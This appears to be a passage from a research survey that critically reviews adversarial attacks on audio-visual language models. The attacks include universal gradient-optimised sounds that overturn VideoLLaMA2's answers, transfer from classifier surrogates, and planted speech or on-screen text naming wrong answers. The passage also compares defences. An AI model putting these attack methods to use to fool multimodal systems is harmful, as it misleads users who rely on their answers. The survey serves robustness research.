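The models discussed so far choose a label from a fixed list. Many newer systems pass a video and its sound to a large language model, which answers questions about them. Results for classifiers may not carry over to these systems, and few researchers have checked. In one small test, adversarial examples built against classifiers fooled such a model on most clips, but the test lacked a basic control. In a larger study, changing only the sound turned almost all of the same model's correct answers into wrong ones, though the noise used was stronger than the original soundtrack.

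### From frames and sound to tokens

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, each represented by a list of numbers. To add video and sound, developers convert them into lists of the same length as those for text tokens. VideoLLaMA2, the model both studies attacked, does this with two encoders, as *SoundBreak* describes. The picture encoder is based on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. For sound, the model first computes a spectrogram with 128 frequency bands and a new column every 10 milliseconds, so a ten-second clip gives about 1,000 columns. A sound encoder turns the spectrogram into feature vectors, and a projection layer converts these to the same length as the lists for text tokens.

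Up to this point, the model resembles the classifiers in earlier sections, but it fuses sound and picture differently. VideoLLaMA2 puts the picture tokens, sound tokens and question into one sequence and passes it through 28 layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention determines how much information each token receives from the others. Sound and picture therefore interact many times, instead of once in a fusion layer.

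The model then writes its answer one token at a time. The loss adds up over the tokens of the correct answer:

L = − Σ over j of log p(a_j | a_1 … a_{j−1}, x_a, x_v, q)

where a_j is the j-th token of the answer and q is the question. If the correct answer is "dog barking" and the model gives the two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the loss is −log 0.72, or about 0.33. If an attack lowers the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.5, the loss rises to about 3.0. An attacker with full access can follow the gradient of this loss back to the waveform and the pixels, as with a classifier.

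There is also reason to expect adversarial examples made on classifiers to work on these models. Jain and colleagues point out that developers often reuse encoders from models trained on one kind of data, and that these encoders keep their weaknesses. They cite an attack that altered images using only surrogate image encoders, yet led Google's Bard assistant to describe the images wrongly.

### Examples made on classifiers

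Zhang and colleagues made 100 adversarial examples with their combined attack and 100 with PAM, the best of the earlier attacks, using a group of their classifiers as surrogates. They gave the clips to VideoLLaMA2 and asked it to name the main object producing the sound. The combined attack succeeded in 74 cases and PAM in 41. In one successful case, VideoLLaMA2 mistook an aeroplane for car racing.

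This is the only evidence that the attack transfers beyond the eight related classifiers. Neither of VideoLLaMA2's encoders appears in those classifiers, and a gap of 33 clips in 100 is too large to be due to chance. However, the success rate was lower than the 100% that the same attack achieved against a classifier left out of the surrogate group.

The evaluation lacks a control showing how VideoLLaMA2 performed on the unaltered clips. If it answered all of them correctly, the combined attack overturned 74 of every 100 answers and PAM overturned 41, which would make PAM moderately successful. If it already got 40 of every 100 wrong, the combined attack overturned 34 of the 60 correct answers and PAM overturned one, which would make PAM almost useless. The combined attack is more effective in both cases.

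Results from other papers don't settle which case is closer. VideoLLaMA2 answered 95.6% of the questions in *SoundBreak*'s main dataset correctly without an attack. But *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* reports that Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a similar model, got 46.60% right on a set of questions about sound. Neither set used Zhang and colleagues' question.

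*VMDT* (2025), a benchmark for models that work with video, pairs each altered clip with its original as a control. It attacked 1,000 clips on each of three surrogate models and kept an altered clip only if the surrogate answered the question correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it, which left 1,523 pairs. It also removed questions that GPT-4o could answer without seeing the video, since a model can get those right even when the frames are altered.

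Zhang and colleagues asked a single question and didn't explain how they decided whether a free-text answer was wrong. An answer such as "an engine" for an aeroplane could be marked right or wrong. As in their other tests, they give no perturbation budgets. If PAM used less of its budget than the combined attack, some of the gap could come from the size of the perturbations. Adding random noise of the same size to the same clips would show how much of the gap this explains.

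### One ten-second sound for every clip

*SoundBreak*, released in January 2026, adds the same ten-second sound to every clip, repeating it if the clip is longer, and leaves the video and the question unchanged. The team started from a recording of ringing bells and adjusted it with gradients computed on many training clips. Computing the gradients requires full access to the model, but the attacker can then add the finished sound to new clips without further computation.

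They tried six objectives, each aimed at a different part of the model, and a seventh that adds all six. They trained the sounds on AVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday videos, and tested them on AVQA and two other datasets. Music-AVQA asks for short answers about musical performances. AVSD asks for a description of people's activities at home, which another language model then marks as correct or incorrect. The success rates below are shares of VideoLLaMA2's originally correct answers, and the last column gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

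| What the objective does | AVQA | Music-AVQA | AVSD | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the correct answer less likely | 10.27% | 10.74% | 50.43% | −11.48 dB |
| Changes the sound features | 89.12% | 12.92% | 57.03% | −1.77 dB |
| Reduces attention to the picture | 18.72% | 7.94% | 49.34% | −1.02 dB |
| Increases attention to the sound | 56.21% | 9.81% | 43.85% | 0.33 dB |
| Randomises attention | 17.24% | 9.81% | 45.67% | 0.05 dB |
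| Changes the language model's internal states | 15.13% | 10.28% | 41.53% | 0.56 dB |
| All six together | 96.03% | 13.80% | 59.48% | −6.23 dB |

The combined objective reduced accuracy on AVQA from 95.6% to 3.9%, even though the model still received the original video. Tian and Xu had found the same effect in a classifier, where changing only the sound reduced accuracy to 3.87%. In this respect, at least, the results for small models also held for a much larger one.

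The second objective lowers the cosine similarity between the features of the altered sound and those of the original. Both sets of features come from the same encoder, so reordering them doesn't change the similarity. This avoids the problem with Zhang and colleagues' misalignment term, which compares features from two different encoders. The second objective is also the simplest of the effective ones, because it doesn't use the picture, the question or the language model. The two objectives that shift attention between the streams did worse, so these results don't suggest that an attack has to exploit the relation between sound and picture.

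An accuracy of 3.9% is oddly low for a multiple-choice test, since guessing among four options would score 25% and a single sound shared by all clips carries no information about which option is correct. The model may often have given answers that weren't among the options. If so, the attack disrupted its ability to answer at all, which is a different failure from mishearing the clip. Reporting the share of answers outside the list would show how often this happened.

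The attack works well on the kind of clip it was trained on and poorly on others. The team trained the sound that succeeded 13.80% of the time on Music-AVQA on other kinds of clip, so that low rate doesn't mean that the model is robust on music. When they used the feature objective to train a sound on Music-AVQA, it succeeded 89.07% of the time there and 2.30% of the time on AVQA.

Sounds trained on Music-AVQA overturned only about 2% of answers on AVQA but between 22% and 31% of descriptions on AVSD. The AVSD figures need caution because a long description contains many details that a judge could mark as wrong, so almost any change to the input may flip some verdicts. Running the test with faint random noise would measure how often this happens.

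### Training length and budget

The first objective, which lowers the probability of the correct answer, looks weak in the table. Further runs show that it can be one of the strongest:

| Training clips | Training steps | Success on AVQA |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 200,000 | 1.93% |
| 20,000 | 400,000 | 73.64% |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 2.16% |
| 10,000 | 500,000 | 93.15% |
| 2,000 | 300,000 | 10.27% |
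| 1,000 | 121,000 | 36.76% |
| 1,000 | 372,000 | 87.00% |

The main comparison uses the run in the 2,000-clip row. An evaluator who stopped there would have concluded that the model keeps about 90% of its correct answers under this attack. With longer training, the same objective overturned 93.15% of them. One setting of one attack was therefore enough to overstate the model's robustness, as weak attacks did for image classifiers. This result also undermines *SoundBreak*'s conclusion that attacks on the encoder are the most effective, since the other objectives might have been as effective with more training.

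The budget experiment has a similar problem. The team trained the feature objective at several budgets until its loss stopped improving. The waveform runs from −1 to 1, so a budget of 1.0 barely restricts the attacker. The success rate was 49.2% at a budget of 0.3, 51.89% at 0.7 and 73.51% at 1.0. The run at 0.7 went through the training clips 265 times and the run at 1.0 only 209 times, so shorter training doesn't explain the lower success rate at 0.7. The team explains the difference by saying that some budgets make it easier to find a good perturbation.

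The main comparison supports that explanation. There, the same objective reached 89.12% after at most 150 passes through the clips. No budget in the paper is larger than 1.0, so the run that reached 73.51% at a budget of 1.0 could have used the same perturbation but did not find it. The rates therefore depend on how well each search went as well as on how robust VideoLLaMA2 is. The team also found that success is sensitive to the random start, but fixed the start instead of averaging over several.

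### How loud is the attack?

*SoundBreak*'s abstract reports success rates of up to 96% and attacks that succeed with low distortion, but these claims are true of different attacks. Only three of the seven attack objectives stay within the paper's limits for low distortion, and the best of them succeeded 56.21% of the time. The attack that reached 96.03% has a signal-to-noise ratio of −6.23 dB, so the added noise carries about four times as much energy as the original sound.

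Even the three quieter attacks add noise almost as strong as the soundtrack, with ratios between 0.05 and 0.56 dB. The team reports no listening test, but people would probably notice a second sound that strong, even if they couldn't tell that it was an attack.

Loudness alone doesn't explain the success rates, though. The loudest sound in the table, at −11.48 dB, carries about 14 times as much energy as the soundtrack, yet it overturned only 10.27% of answers on AVQA. The paper includes no test with ordinary noise, but this failed attack comes close to one. VideoLLaMA2 can apparently answer most of these questions when noise nearly drowns out the soundtrack, presumably by using the picture. The more successful attacks must therefore not only hide the sound but also somehow stop the model from using the picture.

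### Did the attack fail to transfer?

*SoundBreak* concludes that its attacks transfer poorly between models, but it tested transfer with the kind of sound that did worst on AVQA in its main comparison. An attack that rarely works on the model it was trained on can't show much about transfer. The sound trained on VideoLLaMA2 overturned 10.27% of that model's answers, 4.61% of Qwen 2.5 Omni's and 3.62% of Qwen 3 Omni's. The sounds trained on the two Qwen models were weaker, overturning 5.10% and 4.40% of those models' answers. The one from Qwen 3 Omni overturned 3.80% of Qwen 2.5 Omni's answers, nearly as many as on its own model.

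A fairer test would play the Qwen models the sound that succeeded 96.03% of the time on VideoLLaMA2. Two other results give conflicting evidence about what would happen. One suggests that the attack is partly specific to one encoder, because the feature objective reduced the similarity between altered and original sound to 0.50 in VideoLLaMA2's encoder but only to 0.70 or higher in the Qwen encoders.

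However, the same sound ruined the transcriptions of Whisper, a speech recogniser that was not used in the training, 97.38% of the time. Both Qwen models use the same type of sound encoder as Whisper. The team attributes Whisper's failures to the amount of distortion, but the sound that reduces attention to the picture is almost as loud and succeeded against Whisper only 17.99% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues succeeded 74 times in 100, but they changed both streams, computed a new perturbation for each clip and used several surrogates. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so these results don't contradict theirs.

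### Misleading words in newer models

The typographic study mentioned above tested more recent models, including four from Google's Gemini series. Its attacks need no access to the model, and they succeed if the model gives the wrong answer that the inserted words name. On WorldSense, a multiple-choice test about videos with sound, adding only speech had these effects:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Chose the named answer before | Chose it after |
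|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 48.71% | 24.10% | 17.67% | 60.57% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 55.72% | 24.87% | 14.35% | 61.39% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.27% | 37.22% | 9.53% | 43.41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 67.13% | 51.74% | 10.03% | 32.18% |

The two columns measured before the attack provide the control that Zhang and colleagues left out. Qwen2.5-Omni chose the named answer 17.67% of the time before the attack and 60.57% of the time under it. Without the first figure, a reader might credit the attack with the full 60.57%.

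The effect depends heavily on the test. On MMA-Bench, where the speech names an object and the model has 49 labels to choose from, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's accuracy on questions about the picture fell only from 97.11% to 96.96%. The accuracy of an older model, PandaGPT, also hardly changed on WorldSense, but it was only 29.48% before the attack. The study attributes this stability to poor speech recognition. PandaGPT resists attacks on the sound because it makes little use of it, as with the vision-only classifier that did well in Tian and Xu's scoring.

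The study also includes a listening test, which *SoundBreak* lacks. When the added speech was too faint for most people to notice, the rate at which Qwen2.5-Omni chose the answer named in the speech rose only from 18.3% to 25.1%. At the usual volume, it rose by about 43 percentage points, so most of the attack's effect comes from speech that people can hear.

These attacks test a model's susceptibility to misleading content, which is a different weakness from sensitivity to small, computed changes to the input. A person might also answer wrongly after hearing a narrator name the wrong option. A model could improve against one kind of attack but not the other.

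### Should the attacker control one stream or both?

*SoundBreak* argues that changing only the sound is the more realistic threat because attacks on several inputs are hard to coordinate and easy to detect. It adds that an attacker can introduce sound through a compromised microphone, a nearby loudspeaker or a transmission channel, and that changes to sound are much harder to detect than changes to the picture. A single sound that works on every clip suits this setting, since an attacker cannot compute a new perturbation for an event that is still happening.

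Their experiments only partly match that scenario. The team added the sound to digital files, always at the start of the clip. A loudspeaker in a room would start at an arbitrary moment, and its sound would reach the microphone with echoes and background noise. The attacker also needs the model's parameters, and the team reports that the sound doesn't work well on other models. They acknowledge the untested physical conditions and the need for full access as limitations.

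The argument about coordination also doesn't apply to someone who uploads a video file. That person controls both streams and can change them with ordinary editing software. In the typographic study, naming the same wrong answer in both streams was also far more effective than naming it in only one. These are the success rates for Qwen2.5-Omni on MMA-Bench:

| Questions about | Speech only | On-screen text only | Both |
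|---|---|---|---|
| The picture | 24.27% | 50.34% | 83.13% |
| The sound | 34.93% | 46.17% | 83.43% |

A test limited to speech would have missed more than half of the joint attack's successes. It would also have missed the attack on video alone, which was stronger than the attack on speech alone even on questions about the sound.

A worst-case test therefore has to include joint attacks. Tests that attack only one input are still useful, because a company that runs a fixed camera with an exposed microphone may care only about attacks on the sound, and separate results show which stream a defence should protect. However, an audio-only result does not measure a model's overall robustness.

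### Defences

*SoundBreak* tests no defences. In the typographic study, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Omni to resist misleading speech lowered the attack's success rate on WorldSense from 60.6% to 52.0%. This is a small gain, since the rate without an attack is about 18%.

Researchers have made more progress with models that take only images and text. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, studied LLaVA, which joins a CLIP image encoder to a language model. Earlier defences trained the encoder on attacked images but kept its features close to CLIP's, so that developers could swap it in without retraining the rest of the model. Malik and colleagues dropped this restriction and retrained the language model to work with encoders already adversarially trained on a large set of images and captions. Under strong attacks, accuracy on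 questions about images was 11.7% higher on average than with the earlier defences.

Malik and colleagues also tried adversarial training on an ordinary LLaVA model, which then performed worse on both attacked and unaltered images. This seems to conflict with the results for audio-visual classifiers, where adversarial training was the most reliable defence. The results probably differ because the LLaVA training updates the projection layer and the language model, while the fragile features come from the encoder. In the classifier studies, training changed the encoders too. With a robust encoder, Malik and colleagues' procedure raised accuracy by a further 4.3%.

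If sound works the same way, developers should start by training a robust sound encoder. *SoundBreak*'s results fit this idea, because altering the encoder's features was enough to change most answers.

Malik and colleagues also found a defence that needs less computation. Applying strong random transformations to each image before passing it to the model raised an ordinary model's performance under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models. But they assumed that the attacker has the model's parameters and doesn't know about the transformations. Athalye and colleagues defeated similar defences for image classifiers by averaging gradients over many random versions of the input, so this result is weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who knows about the transformations.

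### Tests that can't be compared

The surveys show that few of these studies share a method. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues catalogue, 36 give the attacker no access to the model's internals, 16 give full access, four give partial access and nine mix these conditions. Only 20 focus on making a model give wrong answers. The rest focus on bypassing safety rules, taking control of the model or corrupting its training.

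Wen and colleagues' table of 25 methods includes three attacks on multimodal language models, one targeting spoken conversation and two targeting video. The table labels Zhang and colleagues' attacks as white-box, although most of their results concern transfer to models the attacker can't see.

Even the few studies of models that take both video and sound define a successful attack differently. Zhang and colleagues and *SoundBreak* use two different rules, and the typographic study uses a third, counting only answers that match the one the attack planted. Their success rates of 74%, 96% and 61% therefore can't be compared to determine which model is the most robust.
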